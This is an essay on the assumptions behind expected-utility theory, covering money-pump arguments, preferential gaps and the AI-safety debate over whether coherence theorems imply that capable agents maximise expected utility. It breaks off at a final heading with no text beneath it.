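# Persistent agents and persistent preferences: what expected-utility reasoning assumes about a mind

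## What does expected-utility reasoning assume about the agent?

In economics and much of philosophy, expected-utility theory is the standard account of how to choose between options with uncertain outcomes. It represents a decision maker, or agent, by a set of probabilities for the ways the world might be and a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theory, a rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility.

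The mathematics includes nothing else about the agent. But people apply the theory to agents such as a person, a company or a computer program, which last for a while, change their minds, and are sometimes hard to tell apart from their parts. Anyone using the theory has therefore assumed a good deal about the agent by the time the numbers are in place. A small calculation can reveal most of these assumptions.

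### A choice about an umbrella

Someone going for a walk must decide whether to take an umbrella. Each combination of an option and a state of the weather yields an outcome, which is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome this broadly, so if the walker minds looking foolish with an umbrella in the sunshine, the embarrassment is part of the outcome.

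Suppose a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and the probability of rain is 0.3. Carrying it is worth 6 whatever the weather, since it keeps the walker dry but is a nuisance to hold. Leaving it behind is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in dry weather.

| Option | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 6 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

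Leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 7 compared with 6 for carrying it. A change in either the probabilities or the utilities can reverse this result. If the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), which is greater than 6 only when p is below 0.4. If the forecast were 0.5, carrying it would be better, by 6 to 5. Carrying it would also be better at the original forecast if the umbrella were lighter and the walker then valued carrying it at 8.

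Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, writes the general rule like this:

V(a) = Σ P(s‖a) × U(a & s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world s. U(a & s) is the utility of performing act a in state s, and P(s‖a) is the agent's credence (degree of belief) in s, supposing it performs a. This supposition doesn't change the walker's credences about the weather, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. In Pettigrew's own example, a learner is deciding whether to practise for a driving test, and the supposition matters because practice can change the chance of getting the licence.

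### The axioms and what they prove

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic account of where numbers like 0, 6 and 10 could come from. They start from a preference ordering, a ranking that specifies which option in each pair the agent prefers, or that the agent is indifferent. The options are lotteries, which assign a definite chance to every outcome. These chances are objective, like those of a fair die, so the agent's own opinions about the world play no part at this stage.

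X ≽ Y means that the agent considers X at least as good as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X to Y. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The usual modern statement of expected-utility theory has four axioms.

- Completeness: the agent ranks any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
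- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not alter their ranking. For all X, Y and Z and any p with 0 < p ≤ 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it decides every comparison. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

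Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires all four. Gustafsson defends them with money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent paying for something it could have kept for free.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference ordering over lotteries obeys these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u whose expected values reproduce the ordering. In symbols, X ≽ Y if and only if Σ pX(o)u(o) ≥ Σ pY(o)u(o), where pX(o) is the chance of outcome o in lottery X. Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

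The umbrella case shows roughly how the proof works. The best outcome, a dry walk with free hands, is assigned 10, and the worst, a soaking, is assigned 0. The axioms imply that the walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble with some particular chance of the best outcome and the worst outcome otherwise. Saying that carrying the umbrella is worth 6 means that this chance is 0.6. Independence then lets the theorist replace any outcome in any lottery with the best-or-worst gamble that the agent finds equally good, so every option reduces to a single chance of the best outcome. Leaving the umbrella is as good as a 0.7 chance and carrying it is as good as a 0.6 chance, so the walker prefers to leave it.

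The choice of 10 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary, which is why the theorem fixes utility only up to scale and zero point. If we double every number in the table and add 3, the outcomes are worth 3, 15 and 23. Carrying the umbrella now scores 15 and leaving it scores 17, so the decision is the same. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature. If it is 20 degrees Celsius in Bristol and 10 in Irkutsk, Bristol looks twice as hot, but in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50, and the ratio is different. Likewise, it makes no sense to call a dry walk with free hands "ten-sixths as good" as a walk with an umbrella. But ratios of differences stay the same. The gap between a soaking and the umbrella is one and a half times the gap between the umbrella and free hands, on both the old numbers (6 against 4) and the new (12 against 8).

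Taking the square root of each utility, however, would keep the three outcomes in the same order but reverse the choice, because carrying the umbrella would then score about 2.4 and leaving it about 2.2. The utilities therefore reflect how the agent ranks gambles as well as outcomes.

### What the calculation leaves unsaid

The walker chooses in the morning, but any rain comes in the afternoon. The table lists getting wet as an outcome without specifying who gets wet. Expected-utility reasoning assumes that this is the same person who made the choice.

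Before anyone can assign utilities, somebody has to settle whose ranking they record. The answer is obvious when one adult decides whether to carry an umbrella, but less obvious when a parent packs a bag for a child or a committee votes on umbrellas for the staff. Settling it involves what philosophers call individuation, which means deciding what counts as one agent, as opposed to several agents or a part of one.

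The walker at the door will enjoy the free hands, or suffer the soaking, only if that same person still exists in the afternoon. A defender of the theory can fairly object that utilities rank outcomes, and an agent may care about outcomes in which it has no part, as people do when they buy life insurance. Even a time-slice, the agent as it is at one moment, could choose on behalf of whoever succeeds it if it cared about that person. The objection is correct as far as the axioms go. But the walker gave the soaking a utility of 0 because the walker expected to be the one soaked. Utilities assigned for that kind of reason already assume that the agent persists.

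The agent's ranking may also change before the outcome arrives. A walker who assigned the utilities 0, 6 and 10 this morning no longer holds them if he has come to enjoy the rain by the afternoon. Pettigrew's book is about more serious cases, such as taking up a career or becoming a parent, where it is unclear whether the agent should use the utilities it has when it chooses, those it will have later, or some mixture. In a series of choices, the agent may also make a plan under one ranking and have to carry it out under another. Gustafsson, whose arguments concern such series, stipulates that the agent's preferences stay constant throughout each decision problem.

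In a von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery, the probabilities are given. An afternoon's weather has no stated probabilities, so for the calculation to guide the walker, the walker must have a credence of 0.3 in rain, whether from a forecast or a look at the sky. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but his theorem still requires the agent's preferences to be orderly enough to yield them.

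A person who applies the theory in the ordinary way therefore assumes that there is one identifiable agent, who persists from the choice to the results, keeps stable preferences in the meantime, and has credences about whatever the results depend on. Even a single choice with an immediate result requires an identifiable agent with credences. The assumptions of persistence and stability are needed when the results come later.

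The theorem's requirements are synchronic, meaning that they concern how an agent's preferences fit together at a single time. They don't establish that the agent persists or that its preferences are stable. An agent could satisfy all four axioms on Monday and again on Tuesday with quite different preferences, and it would have a utility function on each day. The theorem also doesn't put the two functions on a common scale. Each has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so a 6 on Monday and a 6 on Tuesday are no more comparable than readings from two thermometers with unknown markings. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong between Monday and Tuesday has to argue separately for a diachronic principle, one that relates preferences at different times.

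### What people use the theory for

How much a false assumption matters depends on the purpose of the calculation. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) distinguishes a normative interpretation, on which agents ought to have probabilistic credences and maximise expected utility, from a descriptive one, on which they actually do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the normative demand concerns only how an agent's attitudes cohere, not whether its desires are appropriate or its beliefs reasonable. For example, a walker who loved being soaked could leave the umbrella at home in a storm without breaking any rule.

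Expected-utility theory has a poor record of describing how people choose. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many shoppers will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to save the same $10 on a $2,295 computer. The best-known laboratory evidence goes back to a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. In the first problem, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people now try for the $5 million. The problems differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, of $1 million in the first problem and of nothing in the second. By independence, then, anyone who prefers the certain million should also prefer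 the 11% chance of $1 million. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this pattern reliably in several versions of the puzzle.

This counts against the descriptive claim but does not refute the normative one, since people may fall short of what they ought to do. Many economists have retreated to a third position, that people behave as if they maximised expected utility, whatever goes on in their heads, and that the theory should be judged by its predictions. Milton Friedman and Savage defended this position in 1948 with the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots can be predicted by assuming he knows the equations of motion, even though he does not.

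There are reasons for caution about that defence. Dekel and Lipman (2021) take the goal of positive economic theory, which studies how things are, to be understanding as well as prediction. A model that leaves out what produces the behaviour is less able to provide understanding. Meacham and Weisberg object that almost any theory approximates the facts by a loose enough standard, so the claim that expected-utility theory does so is interesting only if no equally simple rival does better. They argue that several do, including cumulative prospect theory, a descendant of Kahneman and Tversky's work in which people weigh gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities. They acknowledge that expected-utility theory still has defenders on this point. An as-if description may also work well in one setting and badly in another, so success with insurance contracts, say, is weak evidence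 that it will work for career choices.

### Do utilities explain preferences or only summarise them?

Suppose the walker leaves the umbrella behind and someone asks why. The walker would naturally answer that rain seemed unlikely and the umbrella is a nuisance, citing a credence and a utility as reasons for the preference. On the psychological reading of the theory, they are indeed reasons for it, because credences and utilities are real states of mind and preferences result from them.

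The preference-first reading reverses this order, treating "credence" and "utility" as names for whatever numbers reproduce the preferences. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, objects that if the walker has those utilities because of those preferences, the utilities cannot justify the preferences, and the walker should have no answer when asked for a reason. In fact, people do give reasons. Pettigrew also appeals to the order in which things change. When the forecast worsens from 0.3 to 0.5, the walker becomes more confident of rain and, as a result, comes to prefer taking the umbrella. A preference-first theorist has to say that the preference changed and that the credence is a way of describing the change.

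The preference-first view is attractive because choices can be observed in a way that degrees of desire cannot, so a theorem that derives the numbers from preferences seems to give them some scientific respectability. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that economists typically favour this reading and philosophers the psychological one. He argues that the psychological reading is better for description but that normative theory needs the preference-first one. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the psychological reading for economics too, and compare mental states to electrons, which physicists also accept without observing them directly. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, replies to recent philosophical defenders of the preference-first view. *Decision Theory without Representation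 Theorems* starts from probability and utility instead of constructing them from preferences, and justifies a version of the theory from dominance, roughly the idea that one should prefer an option that does better however things turn out.

The main objection to relying on a representation theorem is that it shows only that some pair of functions fits the agent's preferences, not that the agent has the states named in the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg observe that one could represent a local bank's cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that this would not make it one. Hájek (2008), in *Arguments For - Or Against - Probabilism?*, contends that the argument from representation theorems to the conclusion that credences ought to be probabilities is invalid as it stands, as are three other well-known arguments of the same form.

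In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that a quite different pair of functions can fit the same preferences. In the umbrella example, suppose we measure the walker's confidence on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 10 (certain), by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. Confidence in rain is then 3.7 and confidence in dry weather is 7.3. These are not probabilities, even allowing for the longer scale, because they add up to 11 and certainty is 10. Suppose the walker also follows a different rule, which is to subtract 1 from each degree of confidence, multiply by the utility, and add up the results. Carrying the umbrella scores 54 and leaving it scores 63. The walker makes the same choice as before, and would in every other case, but has no probabilities and does not maximise expected utility.

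Both scores are nine times the old ones, so the new scale may differ from the old only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines when two such representations are different psychological models and when they are the same model in different notation. If Zynda's walker were the only example, it would be tempting to conclude that the difference is only notational.

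Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now thinks that a certain course of action would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the action that keeps her safe, and takes it. The theorem assigns him the same credences and utilities as before the blow, but these are no longer his, and the mismatch is not just a difference in notation. Such a mind may be impossible, but that is a substantial claim about how belief, desire and preference are related, and it is not part of the theorem.

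Meacham and Weisberg argue that if the missing claim is an empirical one about people, the evidence is against it, because people's preferences regularly violate the axioms. Belief and desire are also tied to much besides preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. If the claim instead defines "utility" as whatever number comes out of the theorem, then people who violate the axioms have no utilities, and anyone who has them maximises expected utility automatically, so the advice to maximise it would be empty. If the advice were recast as "have preferences that yield utilities", it would no longer favour any particular option, because each option comes out best on some choice of probabilities and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat credence and utility as notions from everyday psychology that still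 need empirical work to make them precise. That seems right if the numbers are meant to explain a choice, though a theorist who only wants to summarise preferences can ignore it.

The disagreement affects what it means to say that preferences have changed. Suppose the walker leaves the umbrella on Monday and takes it on Tuesday, though the forecast is the same. On the psychological reading, the walker's tastes may have changed, the walker may trust the forecast less, or the walker may have been in a hurry and grabbed whatever hung by the door. A theorist who reads preferences directly from choices can report only a new preference, unless the theory includes an account of error. Meacham and Weisberg note that neither psychologists nor ordinary people attribute every odd choice to an unstable utility function. They look for a bias, habit or impulse that interfered.

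## Why must preferences persist for inconsistency to be costly?

The axioms of expected-utility theory concern an agent's preferences at a single time, but the best-known argument for obeying them is about a series of trades. Gustafsson takes his version of it from a 1955 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues. A university has offered a professor a job, and he goes to see the dean, who has three contracts on his desk:

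- A: a full professorship at $5,000 a year
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious post pays only slightly less. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. His preferences form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, which violates transitivity.

He starts with contract A. For $20, the dean lets him exchange it for C, which he prefers. For another $20 he exchanges C for B, and for a third $20 he exchanges B for A. He now has contract A again and is $60 poorer, and since he still prefers C to A, the dean can begin again. The argument assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free.

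### The same trades without a mistake

Suppose someone likes to wear green at weekends and red on working days. Every Saturday she pays a neighbour a dollar to swap her red shirt for a green one, and every Monday she pays another dollar to swap back. After a year she has the shirt she started with and is $104 poorer. A record of her trades would look just like the professor's.

But she got something for her money. If she had refused to trade, she would have spent her Saturdays in red, which she likes less. The professor never worked under contract C or contract B, so all he got was contract A, which he already had.

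Her preferences differ from his because they are about shirts on particular days. She can prefer green for Saturday and red for Monday at the same time without inconsistency. But dated preferences can still be exploited. Suppose that on Friday she has a voucher for a red shirt next Monday, and that for that Monday she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. Before the weekend was over, a trader could lead her into the professor's mistake by swapping her voucher for yellow, then green, then red again, and charging her a dollar to get the original back.

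### Where the argument assumes persistence

For the dean's scheme to work, the professor must prefer C to A at the first offer, B to C at the second and A to B at the third. If his tastes changed during the meeting, he might rank the contracts C ≻ A ≻ B at first, then B ≻ C ≻ A, and finally A ≻ B ≻ C. Each ranking is transitive, yet he would make the same three trades and lose the same $60. His changing tastes would explain the loss, even if his preferences were consistent at each moment.

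Cyclic preferences can also be harmless if they don't last. If the professor had cyclic preferences when he came in, but lost interest in the other posts once he held contract C, he would stop there. He would have paid $20 for a contract he preferred to his previous one.

Gustafsson rules out both possibilities by stipulating that the agent's preferences stay constant. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) make the same stipulation in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, so the agent still prefers B to C after exchanging A for C.

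Several critics have objected that agents must be allowed to change their minds. Gustafsson replies that the argument targets cyclic preferences, so it succeeds if the professor has to give them up to keep his money. He also thinks the likelihood of meeting such a dean is irrelevant, since whether a person is rational should not depend on luck. Time-slice theorists, who hold that rationality concerns an agent only at a moment, compare the professor's successive stages to separate people with conflicting aims. Gustafsson answers that the stages are stipulated to have the same preferences, so they should be able to avoid working against each other.

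Stipulating that preferences persist is a good way to defend the claim that cyclic preferences are irrational, because the stipulation is then part of a test of what these preferences would do to someone who kept them. It is less useful for predicting that agents with cyclic preferences will lose money. That depends on whether their preferences last through a series of trades, and the argument gives no evidence that they do.

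### Why foresight defeats the simple pump

So far, the professor has taken each offer as it came. But an exploiter who knows more than his victim can take money from anyone, however orderly their preferences. A fair test therefore has to let the professor know the dean's whole plan in advance, and with that knowledge he can avoid being exploited.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz simplify the scheme so that only the last trade costs anything. Let A− be contract A less $20. The professor prefers A to A−, but he still prefers A− to B, and he prefers C to A−. The dean will offer C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and will stop as soon as the professor refuses.

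The professor can use backward induction, predicting what he would do at the last choice and using that prediction to make the earlier ones. At the third offer he would give up B for A−, so accepting the second offer would leave him with A−. He prefers C to A−, so he would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer would then leave him with C, which he prefers to A. So he makes one trade and becomes an assistant professor, without paying for anything he could have kept for free.

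A more persistent dean can still exploit him. Suppose the dean makes three offers regardless of what the professor does, and repeats any offer he refuses. One trade in total gets the professor C, two get him B, and three get him A−. He will trade at the last stage, because each exchange is for something he prefers. At the middle stage, if he has already traded once, he is choosing between A− and B, so he trades. If he has not, he is choosing between B and C, so he also trades. At the first stage, then, trading leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so he trades there too and makes all three trades.

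A weakness of this version is that the professor has to assume he would choose sensibly even after a foolish refusal, though someone who had just acted irrationally might well doubt his next choice.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by putting the payment first. In their Upfront Money Pump, the professor starts with contract A, and the dean begins by inviting him to pay $20 for nothing. The dealings end as soon as the professor accepts an offer.

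| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | What he would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 and keep A | A− | Offer 2 | Accept |
| 2. Exchange A for B | B | Offer 3 | Accept |
| 3. Exchange A for C | C | He keeps A | Accept |

At offer 3, the professor would take C, because he prefers it to A. At offer 2, he knows that refusing would lead to C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. At offer 1, he knows that refusing would lead to B, and he prefers A− to B, so he pays the $20. He leaves with the contract he already had, which he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C, and A to C would have refused them all.

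Every recommended move ends the dealings, so the professor need not trust his judgment after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse offer 1. He would then reach offer 2 with no reason to doubt himself. If it were rational to refuse that too, he would expect to take C at offer 3. But he prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 cannot be rational, and he would take B. Since he prefers A− to B, refusing offer 1 is not rational either. By the same reasoning, he would lose more than a million dollars in a longer series of offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before, provided his preferences stay cyclic however much he owes.

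The professor makes only one choice in the Upfront Money Pump, so the pump requires only that he expect his preferences to last, not that they do. If he believed that by offer 3 he would have come to prefer A to C, he would predict that he would keep A. Since he prefers A to B, he would also refuse offer 2, and he would have no reason to pay at offer 1. He pays the $20 because he believes his current preferences will last.

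### Four ways to choose in sequence

Whether a money pump works also depends on how the agent approaches a series of choices. A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and takes the first step, without asking whether he will carry out the rest. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it, even where he would otherwise have chosen differently.

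A naive chooser with cyclic preferences needs a rule for picking a plan, since for every contract there is another that he prefers. Gustafsson's rule excludes an option X only if some alternative is preferred both to X and to everything that X is preferred to. The rule excludes A−, because A is such an alternative, but it allows A, B and C.

| Style | Simple pump | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
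| Myopic | Makes all three trades and ends with A− | Refuses to pay, keeps A over B, then takes C |
| Naive | May trade twice to get B, then take A− | Refuses to pay and ends with B or C |
| Sophisticated | Trades once and ends with C | Pays at once and ends with A− |
| Resolute | Can plan to keep A, and does | Can plan to keep A, and does |

The scheme that exploits the sophisticated professor therefore fails against the short-sighted one. Each of the first three styles of choice is vulnerable to at least one of the two money pumps, and only resolute choice is safe from both.

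Gustafsson rejects resolute choice on the basis of what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether it is rational to take an option at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Suppose the professor planned to keep A and has now reached offer 3. He can have A or C, and he prefers C. The plan was a means of getting what he wanted, but following it now would get him something he wants less. If he sticks to it anyway, he acts against his own preference, all things considered. If adopting the plan changes his preferences so that he now wants A, his preferences are no longer cyclic. And if adopting it makes the later trades impossible, he had an extra option of binding himself in advance, which was not part of the dean's scheme and for which the dean could charge.

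Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, is more sympathetic to planning. He argues that an exploiter can catch a competent agent only if the agent decides issues one by one. If the professor made a single decision about all the offers, he could easily calculate that refusing them all beats paying for A. The same is true of Dutch books, the corresponding schemes against an agent's probabilities, when they involve several bets. Rabinowicz therefore treats these arguments as advice to agents to satisfy the axioms if they are going to make decisions separately. Most agents have to decide separately at least some of the time, because considering everything at once is laborious and a person may lack the self-control to stick next year to choices made today.

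The philosopher Isaac Levi doubted that a series of trades could show anything irrational. At the first offer, the professor can accept or refuse it, but he can only predict how he will respond to the others. He can't choose at that point to refuse them all, so he never passes over an available option that would have been better. Levi compared the professor's loss to a tax on having certain preferences, and saw changing one's preferences to avoid a tax as sour grapes. Rabinowicz responds by altering the example so that the professor could settle the whole series at the start but never does. The better option was then available, and he lost money by not considering it. Gustafsson adds that when the professor can't rely on himself to refuse the later offers, his cyclic preferences are the reason.

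Levi had another objection to cycles, which does not depend on preferences persisting. If the professor is offered A, B and C together, he cannot choose any of them without passing over one he prefers. Rabinowicz replies that an agent might find one of them worth choosing when considering all three, since comparing options in pairs need not settle what to choose from a larger set. He calls such cycles benign. If he is right, a professor who made all his decisions at once could tolerate a cycle indefinitely.

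### Can an agent escape by redescribing the outcomes?

The professor could also deny that his preferences ever formed a cycle. He might say that he prefers A− to B but doesn't prefer "A− when I could have kept A for free" to B. If that counts as a separate outcome from A−, he can refuse to pay at offer 1 without acting against any preference.

The person with the shirts legitimately did something similar when she distinguished green on Saturday from green on Monday. But if an agent may distinguish outcomes in any way it likes, no sequence of trades can show that its preferences are inconsistent. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes this problem as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had raised it. A creature that twitches on the ground maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function has the value 1 when it does whatever it in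 fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. Any other creature can be given a utility function of this kind, and it too would maximise expected utility perfectly.

Gustafsson therefore limits redescription. On his principle, two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. John Broome earlier proposed that outcomes count as different exactly when it is rational to prefer one to the other. The two principles differ only if there are outcomes that a rational agent must leave unranked, which count as different on Gustafsson's principle but as the same on Broome's.

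In one of Gustafsson's examples of this limit, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle only if staying at home is the same outcome in both comparisons. Staying at home may be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but it isn't when the alternative is Rome. It is reasonable to care about being a coward, so these are different outcomes and there is no cycle. Gustafsson thinks it would not be reasonable to care for its own sake about the unchosen alternative, or about whether one has been money-pumped. Once the professor can no longer have A for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

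Some limit of this kind is needed, but Gustafsson acknowledges that his restriction departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would judge only how desires fit together. The restriction is also open to dispute in particular cases. Many people hate being taken for a fool and would give up money to avoid it. They are not obviously irrational, and a professor who felt that way would have a genuine reason to turn the dean away.

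### A pressure towards coherence

Grace deals with the twitching creature differently, judging its coherence by whether its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has. An observer may be able to invent a utility function that fits that behaviour, but this doesn't make the creature coherent.

Her example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership provided. An observer could explain this by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it really wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting something it values and so has a reason to change. Its makers,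 or competition from less wasteful systems, may also push it to change.

Grace claims only that this pressure exists, not that it always makes agents coherent. She notes that humans remain incoherent about the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. She also acknowledges that an agent which values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days is not incoherent, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner may have a reason to change it, if the owner values red balls the same way all week.

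The argument depends on the psychological reading of preference. If preferences are simply read off choices, there is nothing inside the assistant for its behaviour to conflict with. Grace recognises this difficulty and compares two couples sitting in parked cars, one because they enjoy it and the other because they cannot agree where to go. Both cars stay parked for now, but we expect the second couple to eventually agree and drive off.

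Another way to limit redescription is to assign value only to the final state. The AI researcher John Wentworth did this in what he called a toy coherence theorem, where an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action has a definite result. He showed that some ways of behaving in such a world are optimal only if every final state is equally good. Suppose there are three rooms, and the agent can move to any of them at every step but always stays where it is. Staying in the first room is optimal only if no other room is better. The same is true of the second and the third, so always staying is optimal only if all three rooms are equally good.

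The theorem shows that not every behaviour maximises an interesting utility function if the function can depend only on final outcomes. It also assumes persistent preferences, because a single assignment of values has to justify the agent's choices at every step and from every starting point. And it assumes that the agent ranks all the rooms. An agent that could not compare them might also stay wherever it was, without giving up anything it preferred.

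### Is there a general coherence theorem?

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If this claim were a theorem, it would be a reason to expect advanced AI systems to be expected-utility maximisers, since a highly capable system would presumably not needlessly give up things it values.

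The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's describes what happens to agents that violate its axioms. Dutch book theorems involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The closest candidate is a result in statistics called the complete class theorem, which connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies. But it assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over outcomes.

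Thornley thinks money-pump arguments don't fill the gap, because they rest on substantive assumptions about how agents choose. The dispute is partly about words, since every theorem has conditions. For instance, one can prove that an agent with cyclic preferences is open to a money pump if it has a price for every possible exchange. But an agent that can price every exchange already has complete preferences, and completeness is the axiom Thornley doubts. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also need completeness, though his argument against cycles does not.

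Completeness rules out what Gustafsson calls preferential gaps. Suppose someone has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra €100 from the Lisbon employer would make her prefer that job. If the jobs are so different that she still has no preference after the improvement, she has a gap. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, so she can have a preference between jobs she hasn't yet compared. If she has a gap, she wouldn't rank either job at least as high as the other even after comparing them.

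A gap seems to leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose she holds the Lisbon offer. She can swap it for Oslo, because she doesn't prefer Lisbon. She can then swap Oslo for the Lisbon job less €100, because she doesn't prefer Oslo to that either. If she makes both swaps, she ends up €100 worse off than if she had done nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that coherence theorems point to expected utility, replied to Thornley along these lines. Wherever an agent has no preference, an exploiter can move it in whichever direction completes the money pump, and the agent has no reason to object.

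But she has no reason to agree either. Thornley points out that she can protect herself with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She has given up Lisbon, so she will refuse Lisbon less €100 and keep Oslo. She doesn't prefer the reduced Lisbon offer to Oslo, so by her own preferences she loses nothing by refusing.

Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it reasons by backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, which conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. The agent would have foreseen that both were worse than X and taken X when it could.

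Yudkowsky also complained that Thornley's argument proved too little. A rock cannot be exploited because it has no preferences, he argued, but that does not make it a counterexample to a theory of powerful agents. He wanted to see a system that steers the future effectively, cannot be described as maximising expected utility, and still does not pursue dominated strategies. Thornley replied that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and be as capable as one likes. This answers the logical objection, but it doesn't show that the processes that produce capable agents will leave them with many gaps. Yudkowsky may still be right that they won't, but that is a claim about how agents arise, and no theorem establishes it.

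### What memory does for an agent with gaps

Gustafsson has a stronger pump for gaps, which he calls the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose the woman holds the Lisbon offer and has the following chances to end the dealings:

1. Keep Lisbon and pay €100.
2. Keep Lisbon and pay €200.
3. Take Oslo.
4. Take Oslo and pay €100.

If she refuses all four, she keeps Lisbon for free. Suppose that none of these payments is large enough to make her prefer one city to the other. At step 4 she might go either way. Refusing at step 3 therefore risks leaving her with Oslo less €100 and could not lead to anything she prefers to Oslo, so she would take Oslo as a precaution. At step 2 she would in effect be choosing between Lisbon less €200 and Oslo, and again might go either way. Refusing at step 1 therefore risks a payment of €200 and could not lead to anything she prefers to Lisbon less €100, so she pays €100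 for Lisbon, which she could have kept for free.

Thornley's policy defeats this pump too. If she turns down the chance to pay €100, she will not later pay €200, and if she turns down Oslo, she will not later take Oslo minus €100. Knowing this, she can safely refuse every offer and keep Lisbon.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy, on which an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. He agrees that a rational requirement to follow this policy would block the pump, but he denies that there is such a requirement. At step 4, the woman can choose Lisbon, or Oslo at €100 less. The only objection to the reduced Oslo offer was that she could have had Oslo at full pay, and she no longer can. By separability, it isn't irrational for her to take the reduced offer now.

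Gustafsson may be right about what rationality demands without harming Thornley's case, which is about what capable agents are likely to be like. An agent that is free to depart from its plan may do so and lose money. But for Thornley's purposes, it is enough that a harmless habit would save capable agents that money, and Gustafsson's argument doesn't show that they won't have the habit. An agent that relies on the habit must still remember what it has turned down, so it avoids the need for complete preferences by carrying that memory from one choice to the next.

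Sami Petersen has worked out a formal version of this approach. His agent compares whole plans, discards any plan it likes less than another, picks freely among the rest, and then sticks to its pick. This agent avoids dominated plans without filling the gaps in its preferences, but its choices can mislead an observer. Someone who saw the woman keep Oslo and refuse the reduced Lisbon offer might conclude that she preferred Oslo. She might choose the other way if she faced the same two offers tomorrow without having first turned down Lisbon at full pay.

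### Representing gaps with a set of utility functions

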